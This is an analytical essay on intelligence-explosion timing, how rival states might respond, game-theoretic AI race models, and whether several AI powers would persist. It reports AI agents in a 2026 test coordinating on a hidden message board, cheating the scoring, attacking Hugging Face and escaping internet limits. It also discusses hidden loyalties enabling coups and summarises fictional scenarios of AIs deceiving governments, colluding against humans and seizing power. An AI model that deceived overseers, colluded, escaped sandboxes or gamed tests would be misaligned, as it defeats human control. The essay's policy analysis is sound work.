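Rivals could also gain time if the leader slowed down to check that its AI is safe. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and spends two of them on these checks, which cuts its lead to one month. If an attack takes two months and rivals need two weeks to build a defence once they catch up, they can now stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. A leader that skips the checks keeps its three-month lead but runs a greater risk that its AI is unsafe.

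### Taking a state from inside

A company couldn't easily defeat the army of the country it works in, but it might be able to take power without doing so. Davidson and colleagues describe how a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize control of a government. Today a coup needs many human supporters, and any of them can refuse. AIs that replaced soldiers and officials could be loyal to a single person.

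That loyalty could be secret. The head of an AI company might order the company's AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after. Eventually the armed forces might buy robots and drones that passed every security test and then took part in a coup. Researchers have already built small-scale examples of models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

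People with exclusive access to the best AI could also use it to plan a coup, design new weapons or hack a state's existing military robots. A short lead could make that access very valuable. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress. In that case, a rival four months behind would trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT.

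In the model's terms, a coup shortens attack time because the state has already manufactured and deployed the weapons. Its organisers may not need many of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

This route might work better in a slower takeoff than in a very fast one. If an explosion lasted two months, most armies would have little time to buy autonomous weapons, so there would be fewer to seize. Over several years there could be many more, but other companies and officials would also have more time to inspect the systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that AI with one hidden loyalty can't control everything. That protection requires several good suppliers, which are less likely to exist if one project is far ahead.

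A coup wouldn't by itself stop rivals abroad. *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report, suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to first seize the United States, or whichever country led in superhuman AI. The new ruler would gain that country's chips, factories and nuclear weapons, and could use them to hold other countries back. But countries with nuclear submarines could still retaliate.

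## What rivals can do before and during an explosion

A country without nuclear submarines needs another way to stop a leader. It could steal the leader's AI, sabotage its data centres, cut off its supplies or negotiate a limit on AI development. A government could also seize an AI company on its own territory. All of these take time, and most can't begin until somebody has noticed the takeoff.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014), in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, called a takeoff fast if it took days, weeks or months, and slow if it took years or decades. They expected a slow takeoff to leave more competitors, because the first developer would probably license copies of its AI and others would have time to catch up. The public would also have time to become alarmed, which might increase safety work by a factor of hundreds.

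Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure several powers would be better than one, but they thought having several would at least keep the balance of power closer to the existing one for a while. They advised technical researchers to prepare mainly for a fast takeoff, since it would leave little time for anyone else to do that work. But people choosing a broader strategy shouldn't assume the takeoff will be fast, because their choices may affect its speed.

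### How long each response takes

Hacks can go undetected for months. In March 2020, hackers began hiding malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, whose customers included several US government departments. A security firm did not find it until December.

Theft can be much quicker for someone who already has access. Meta began sharing its LLaMA language model with approved researchers in late February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. A company that guarded its model closely would be a harder target, and placing a spy there could take months or years.

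Sabotage also depends on preparation. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant in about 2009 and 2010, but versions of it existed by 2007. Bombing is faster once the plans exist. In June 2025, after years of planning, American bombers flew from Missouri to Iran's nuclear sites in about 18 hours.

Governments can seize a company in days if they have the legal power. Silicon Valley Bank announced heavy losses on 8 March 2023, and regulators took it over two days later. Without clear legal power, a seizure may not last. President Truman seized the American steel industry in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

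Sanctions are quick to impose but slow to work. The United States blocked dealings with Russia's central bank four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the war went on for years. Treaties usually take longest. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on medium-range nuclear missiles in 1981, and their treaty took effect in 1988.

The table gives a rough judgement of which responses would fit into takeoffs of different lengths.

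| Response | Time in a real case | Takeoff of days | Takeoff of months | Takeoff of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a hidden operation | 9 months (SolarWinds) | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
| Stealing a model | 1 week (LLaMA) | Only with access already in place | Yes | Yes, more than once |
| Sabotage | 2 years or more (Stuxnet), under a day (bombing, once planned) | Only if ready beforehand | If mostly ready beforehand | Yes |
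| Seizing a company | 2 days (Silicon Valley Bank) | Just possible | Yes | Yes |
| Sanctions | 4 days to impose (Russia) | Too late to have much effect | Some effect | Yes |
| Treaty | 7 years (missiles) | No | Only if nearly agreed beforehand | Perhaps |

If detection takes a month, and a government then needs a week to decide and a week to act, the whole response takes about six weeks. In the 17-month example, the leader's software gets only about 1.2 times better during the first six weeks. If the same response begins in month 16, the software gets nearly six times better before the response is complete.

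### Acting before it starts

Rivals who expect a very short explosion have the strongest reason to act before it begins, because they may be unable to act later. The rivalry may already have begun. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

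Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that racing is dangerous for the United States because the country might lose the race, the race might cause a war, and whoever wins might lose control of the AI.

War is a risk partly because AI is hard to measure. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they have no reliable way to compare AI systems, so two countries might each go to war expecting to win. One of them might not know that its rival had already broken into its networks. Rendall and colleagues add that a nuclear power that feared a disarming strike might shoot first in a crisis, even if countermeasures would defeat the strike.

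They also don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American rush to win such a race might provoke China to join it. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety both at home and with others.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to deter one another from an intelligence explosion. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works as follows:

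1. A state that builds superintelligence first might dominate the others or lose control of the AI. Either would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals therefore spy on its AI projects and look for signs of a bid for dominance.
3. If they see one, they sabotage it. They might start by secretly tampering with training runs, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally bomb them.
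4. Every state knows that its rivals would do this, so none makes the attempt.

A state doesn't need the best AI to threaten a rival's large data centres, because they are easy to find and hard to defend. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists to some extent, but that keeping it stable would require care. They recommend that states tell each other in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and make it easier to see what happens inside them.

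Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but MAIM requires rivals to act before the leader succeeds, so it may fail if an explosion is very fast or well hidden. If rivals need a month to detect a two-week explosion, they will find out too late to stop it, and a leader who knows this has little reason to be deterred.

The main reply is that rivals don't need to catch the explosion itself, because they can place spies and prepare sabotage years earlier. They can also treat certain preparations as a reason to act, such as a state moving a huge number of chips into secret research or suddenly closing its projects to inspection. Sytsma's result that late intervention rarely stops an explosion also favours acting early.

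This works best against a project that needs a new and unusually large data centre. It works less well if a company can start a software explosion on chips it already uses to serve customers, because the buildings would look the same from outside. Acting on early signs also means more false alarms, and bombing a data centre that turned out to be harmless could start a war. MAIM is therefore more convincing when the lead-up to an explosion is gradual than when it is sudden.

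### Four strategic worlds

States might also decide not to race because they fear the result. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when a purely self-interested state would do this. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't had peer review. The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. If a state that raced builds superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance of losing control of it, which is a catastrophe for both. The model has four variables:

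- the capability gap, Δ (delta), which is how far ahead the leader is, with 0 meaning that the states are level
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything
- the cost of catastrophe, C, measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence

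This σ is unrelated to the earlier σ for chips and researchers. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

Take two equally capable states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one of them races instead, its chance rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is

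0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

When C is above about 1.6, this is below 0.5, so neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause. But a state that pauses while its rival is already racing cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 18% and still faces most of the danger. Pausing alone makes sense only if C is above about 8.9.

The model's formulas give the following ranges for C, with the same values of W and σ.

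| Capability gap | Only a race is stable ("Preemption") | A race and a mutual pause are both stable ("Trust") | Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") | Only a mutual pause is stable ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In Trust, both states would prefer to pause, but each will do so only if it believes the other will too. In Subversion, the leader is so likely to win that it doesn't need to take risks. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and it thinks this is worth the danger.

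The model doesn't include the length of a takeoff, but length affects W, which partly depends on how quickly winning leads to military power. In a slow takeoff the loser has more time to catch up, so W should be lower. If it fell to 0.3, two equal states could keep a mutual pause even if C were zero. A fast takeoff pushes W towards 1 and makes racing more attractive. More uncertainty makes a pause easier to keep, because neither state can be confident that sprinting would win. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.8.

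The threshold also depends on the fixed 15%, and would rise to about 3.8 if governments thought that racing carried only a 1% risk. Governments act on what they believe about these numbers, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, and government action such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so government concern can also fall.

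The model includes neither sabotage nor any way to verify that the other side has paused. Each state chooses only once, whereas a real state could pause now and race later. The model also ends when somebody builds the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would leave less room for a stable pause.

### How fast institutions moved in 2026

The events of 2026 give some idea of how quickly companies and governments respond to a shock. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026).

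METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to trace it to agents running on its own systems, even though it could read all the records there. A foreign government watching from outside would presumably have needed longer.

Companies may also have too many warnings to follow up quickly. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused real harm.

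The companies paused training later. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported that month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

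OpenAI reacted faster the next time. On 20 September an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped that training run. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

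A company that can stop its own training within days could in principle interrupt an explosion that lasts weeks. But it can't stop its competitors, and a company that pauses alone loses some of its lead. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI (September 2026). Neither promise limits how fast a company can develop AI. Three days later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

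Governments acted at about the same time. On 25 September, eleven weeks after the July attack, the United States announced a channel for exchanging reports of AI incidents with China, and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The next exchange is due by November, Axios reported in September. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court, according to NDTV Profit (September 2026). On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

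It took about eleven weeks to get from a serious incident to a voluntary agreement and a plan for more talks. An explosion lasting a year would leave time for that, but probably not for a binding limit on AI development. The institutions were also responding to an attack that its victim had made public. A company that hid an intelligence explosion would give them much less to respond to.

### Plan A

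One way to give rivals more time is to prevent a fast explosion. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group Kokotajlo runs, published a proposal to do this. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists Larsen as one of the proposal's six authors. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the proposal, "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without intervention, it would have arrived in 2030.

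Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, which lets both countries take their time without fearing that the other will race ahead. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a long interview with Kokotajlo, it has four principles:

- Governments ban rapid intelligence explosions, so AI keeps improving but at a more ordinary pace.
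- AI companies publish their research methods and what happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI.
- If the deal breaks down, states can destroy the computing power built since it began.

The plan lengthens the takeoff and shortens the followers' lag. Transparency should also speed up detection, since inspectors would already be in place. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion. According to the plan, a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, treats the breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than secret projects.

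Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why a breakdown could be so dangerous. The plan slows software progress but lets the number of chips keep growing. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table shows how this would affect an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

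| Year the deal breaks down | Computing power (2030 = 1) | Speed of the explosion (2030 = 1) | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 | About 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 | About 600 | About 14 hours |

The deal would give rivals up to ten more years before the explosion, but if the deal failed, they might have much less time once the explosion began. The 14-hour estimate is probably too short, since it assumes that the same relationship holds across a 10,000-fold increase in computing power. If each round of self-improvement takes at least a few days, the explosion could not finish overnight, however many chips were used. Two weeks is easier to believe, and would still be too short for most of the responses in the earlier table.

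Companies would publish new algorithms, and an international body would ban the ones it judged too dangerous to use. A cheating state would also have the advantage of being able to start using all the banned algorithms at once.

To prevent this, the plan includes a threat similar to MAIM, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would also need regular permission from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need it from the United States.

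Forethought doubts that detection or destruction would be quick enough. A delay of a few days might let the explosion finish, or let the cheating country copy its improved AI to somewhere safe. Forethought worries most that the other side wouldn't carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Both countries would have kept older chips in reserve, but China has far fewer of them, so its computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. By then both economies would depend heavily on AI, so each government would be under enormous pressure to hold back.

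Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the economy before anyone had checked it. Forethought also suggests that rivals stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly instead, which would make an explosion after a breakdown slower. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and AI improved in this way might be harder to make safe. Forethought isn't sure which approach is better, but it would start with slow software progress because adding chips later is easier than destroying them.

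A commenter on the plan's announcement fears that open research could produce an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. Thousands of groups might then be able to build one, and inspecting large data centres would be of little use.

"Plan A" gives a 5–20% chance that something like its scenario happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. In an August interview with Lawfare, he said he might have been wrong to include almost nothing important in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects that slowing American AI progress would also slow China's, which depends heavily on it.

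## Whether several AI-empowered actors would last

Plan A aims to bring several companies in several countries to superintelligence at about the same pace, but they might not stay separate for long. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a multipolar world could later become a singleton through a new breakthrough, conquest or agreement.

### Three ways back to one power

A second intelligence explosion may follow the first. If progress stalls and then resumes, whoever makes the next breakthrough could gain a decisive advantage. Bostrom considered, for example, a world full of software copies of human brains in which somebody later builds a much better artificial mind.

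If each breakthrough had a 20% chance of producing a singleton, the chance that there would still be several powers would be 33% after five breakthroughs and 11% after ten. But a singleton is inevitable in the long run only if the risk stays high. If better defences halved the risk after every breakthrough, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, several powers would have about a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely.

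Conquest may benefit AIs more than it benefits people. Strong parties today usually trade with weak ones instead of robbing them. *Paths to singleton* attributes this to the fact that conquest takes a lot of resources and wastes much of what it wins, since much of what people can produce depends on their own skills and cooperation. But an AI could copy itself onto captured computers and use them as well as the previous owner did.

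A weaker AI could deter a stronger one from attacking to seize its software and hardware by arranging for them to become useless if it lost. A stronger AI that has put everything into research and trade might be defeated by a weaker one that has specialised in fighting. A group of AIs would all do better if none of them armed, but the first to arm would gain an advantage over the rest.

The third route is agreement, which doesn't require one actor to defeat the others. States find it hard to unite because each fears that the others will cheat. Bostrom thought advanced AI might make treaties easier to enforce, for example if the parties jointly built an AI to enforce them. If nobody could escape its enforcement, the parties would have formed a singleton in his broad sense.

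### Economies with nobody in charge

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which power stays divided among many actors for as long as he is willing to predict. Its workers are "ems", software copies of human brains, and most are copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Because anyone can make another copy of a good worker, wages fall to about what it costs to run one. Ems still have employers, cities, rivals and property, and they depend on one another's specialised work, so no single firm can do without the rest. Humans no longer earn wages, but those who own investments can live well from them.

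Hanson suggested that the era of ems (emulated human brains) might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a person, so it would experience that period as a thousand years or more. Ems would have time for a long history of trade and politics, while human governments might get little done.

The engineer Eric Drexler gave a different argument for a plural future in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would propose new AI designs and others would test them, so AI could speed up its own development without any single AI that improves itself or has long-term plans for the world. People could also have competing services check each other's work.

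Drexler's argument is good evidence that superhuman ability doesn't have to come from one ambitious agent. It is weaker evidence that nobody would build such an agent anyway. Customers often prefer one AI that can carry out a whole project to twenty that each need instructions, and AI companies now sell general agents for this reason. A single company could also own thousands of specialised AIs, and if it could overrule everyone else, the world would still be unipolar.

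### Two AI powers in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined fast takeoff with two AI powers in enough detail to check the timing. It presents this scenario as one of many possible futures. The main actors are OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain has an AI that surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and one far better than people at every kind of thinking by December, so the takeoff lasts about nine months.

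In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, close to the seven-month average Epoch AI measured for real Chinese models. In February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours but relies on years of infiltration. DeepCent is only two months behind by August and three by November, so the short lag depends heavily on a successful theft.

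Two months is still a long time at that speed. In August, OpenBrain's AI makes the company's algorithms improve 25 times as fast, so two months bring about as much progress as four years would without AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress during 2027 might plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than in their story. If DeepCent stayed two months behind OpenBrain and both takeoffs lasted nine months, as in the story's timeline, the takeoffs would overlap for seven months. At five times the speed, OpenBrain would finish in under two months, just before DeepCent began. At one-fifth the speed, the overlap would last about three and a half years.

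In *AI 2027*, researchers suspect in October 2027 that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits to follow both possible decisions.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's decision | Keep using Agent-4 | Slow down and investigate, then shut Agent-4 down |
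| The American lead | Three months in November 2027 | Gone by December 2027, then slowly regained |
| The American AI in the final deal | Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4's goals | Safer-4, which serves its American overseers |
| The Chinese AI | DeepCent-2, which doesn't care about China | The same |
| Date of the deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
| What governments learn | Neither knows whose interests it serves | The White House gets an accurate account, and China gets a false one |

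In the race ending, the two AIs agree during 2028 to support each other's interests against humans. Each persuades its own country that the other country is building terrible weapons, and both countries let their AIs run new factories and armies. The countries then make peace by replacing both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two AIs that designed it, though people believe it will serve both countries, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

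In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain falls back on a safer model that speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. The US government makes the five next-best American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China. The AIs divide the resources of space according to their power, so Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 would also help overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent.

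The AIs don't trust each other, so they design Consensus-1, an AI that puts enforcing the treaty above any later order, and computer chips that can run nothing else. Both countries gradually replace their old chips with these. If one side broke the agreement after replacing 30% of its chips, it would have to fight the AIs on that 30% as well as its opponent. Neither side has to find every hidden computer, because once most chips run Consensus-1, a country would have to defeat the AIs on its own chips before it could attack the other.

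This is a possible answer to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's worry that AIs couldn't trust one another to keep a deal. But no one has built anything like it, and a flaw in the joint design could favour whichever AI noticed it first. If the method works, it also makes a world with several powers less stable, because two powers that can bind each other permanently can form a singleton. Rodriguez and Cox say the scenario ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

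### Whether humans are still a party

Two AIs that bargain because neither can overrule the other count as a multipolar world under the definition used so far, but their governments may no longer be parties to the bargain. A useful test is whether a government understands the deal well enough to refuse it. In the race ending, neither government does. In the slowdown ending, the United States arguably does, but China does not.

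Speed is only part of the reason. By mid-2028 in the race ending, the copies of Agent-5 have lived through a century in six months, so they think about 200 times as fast as people. They would have almost four years to plan while a cabinet deliberated for a week, and no human could follow their negotiations as they happened. But replacing a country's chips takes much longer than a negotiation, and people who knew what the new chips were for would still have time to stop the replacement. The Chinese government loses that chance because its AI deceives it.

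The humans in the story also waste time they have. In November 2027 of the race ending, China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses because his side is winning. In December of the slowdown ending, diplomats consider several kinds of agreement and choose none.

Starting with more competitors doesn't necessarily mean that several will last. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts with three American companies a month apart, which is closer to the real competition of 2026. By November 2027, two of them have merged, and the president has forced the third to sell most of its computing power to the merged company. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with DeepCent's AI. A reader's comment on the scenario describes a settlement in which another Consensus-1 enforces limits on how much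 of space each AI can use.

These are all fictional scenarios, and the same team wrote two of them, so their agreement is weak evidence that several competing powers would end up this way. They do show that several AIs could survive a takeoff and people could still face a single power a year or two later.

### Whether copies count as one

In the version with three American companies, Agent-4 also publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. If they all accepted, what looked like dozens of AI powers might really be one, because every copy of Agent-4 would have the same goals and the governments couldn't change them.

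*Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals coordinate so well that they amount to one agent. This holds if every copy of an agent wants the same state of the world, but not if each copy mainly wants its own survival, because then two identical copies have a reason to fight over the last computer. Hanson expected copies of the same person to form clans that trust each other more than outsiders, but he still described the copies as having separate jobs and lives.

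Copies also need to communicate. In the race ending, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory and act almost as a single mind. In the slowdown ending, researchers cut Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory and question them separately. The copies all give the same simple excuse, that their research is too complicated to explain, but contradict each other on the details. So identical copies can settle on an obvious plan without talking, but they need to coordinate to keep a complicated lie consistent.

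The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provided some evidence. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, which should have isolated them, but about 700 of them joined the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. The board carried more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

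The agents began cooperating quickly. Greenblatt writes that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. But about 500 agents didn't take part in the attack. In a passage quoted in the online discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, one of them decides that another agent's uploads are malicious and refuses to join in.

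Hundreds of agents can therefore act together without anyone planning it, though these agents fell well short of acting as a single mind. Cooperation was also fairly easy for them, since they were all trying to do well on the same test and didn't have to divide anything scarce, so the incident is weaker evidence about what copies working for rival governments would do.

In the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) question whether even one AI is really one mind. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through hard problems by simulating a debate between different points of view, and that strengthening this debate makes the models more accurate. The behavior appeared when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, without training them to debate.

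They see the same pattern in history, where language, writing and law made groups more intelligent without improving individual brains. A Sumerian clerk could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy those accounts supported. They therefore expect the next intelligence explosion to grow like a city, from billions of people and even more AI agents. They call the idea of a single godlike machine almost certainly wrong.

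This may be right about where intelligence comes from, but it doesn't settle who would hold power. A debate inside a model still ends in one answer, and Evans and colleagues point out that a company or a state contains many people but acts as one body. Their comparison with the major transitions in evolution could even support a singleton, since in several of them independent organisms combined into a larger one and lost the ability to live alone.

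### Whether several powers would be safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single AI wins, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would share human values, and these might protect people. Even without many such allies, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

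The expected share of friendly AIs is 10% either way, so the argument depends on how many friendly AIs humanity needs. The table shows the chances for eleven equally powerful AIs, if each turns out well or badly independently of the others.

| Friendly AIs that humanity needs | Chance of having at least that many out of eleven |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.03% |

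Humanity would be better off with eleven AIs than with one if it needs only one or two of them to be friendly, and worse off if it needs three or more. *AI 2027* illustrates both possibilities with only two AIs. In one ending, a friendly AI called Safer-4 protects its overseers' interests in a deal with a hostile AI, while in the other, neither AI is friendly and they join forces against everyone else.

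The chance also depends on whether each AI turns out friendly or hostile independently of the others. If all eleven developers used the same flawed training method, the AIs might all turn out the same way, and the chance would go back to 10%. More varied AIs would avoid this, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that they would also be harder to make safe with a single strategy. Encouraging more projects also makes an agreement never to build such AIs less likely.

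Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see endless war as the greatest risk of plurality, since it could kill humans even if no one targeted them. A singleton is mostly a one-time gamble, whereas several powers could go to war in any year. If humanity's chance of survival starts at the 69% in the table, a 1% yearly risk of a war that destroyed humanity would bring it below 10% in about 190 years, and a 5% risk would do so in under 40. They accept that a singleton could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough.

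Competition could also harm people without a war. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" of companies that hand their management to AI because those that don't are less competitive. The companies increasingly trade with one another and become harder for people to understand or control. Eventually, even if none of the AIs is trying to kill people, the companies use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

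One objection is that the owners also need to breathe, so if their AIs really served them, they could order the companies to stop. But an owner who did this alone would lose business to the others and save very little oxygen, so the owners would have to act together to save themselves.

Competition could also make restraint less and less effective. Suppose half the companies in an economy set aside resources for people, and so double in size only nine times while the others double ten times. When the faster half has doubled 20 times, the careful half is a quarter as large as the faster half. After 100 doublings, it is about a thousandth as large. If the faster half doubled every month, a pace Hanson considered possible, 100 doublings would take a little over eight years.

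Laws could prevent it by requiring every company to set aside the same amount. Evans and colleagues suggest that governments use AIs with explicit values, such as fairness and transparency, to check the AIs of companies and of other branches of government. This might work within a country, but countries compete too, and one that relaxed its rules could grow faster than the rest. A treaty might prevent this. If it covered only a few matters, such as pollution and weapons, countries could stay independent in most other ways. But they would need to agree on it while the careful countries still had enough power to insist.
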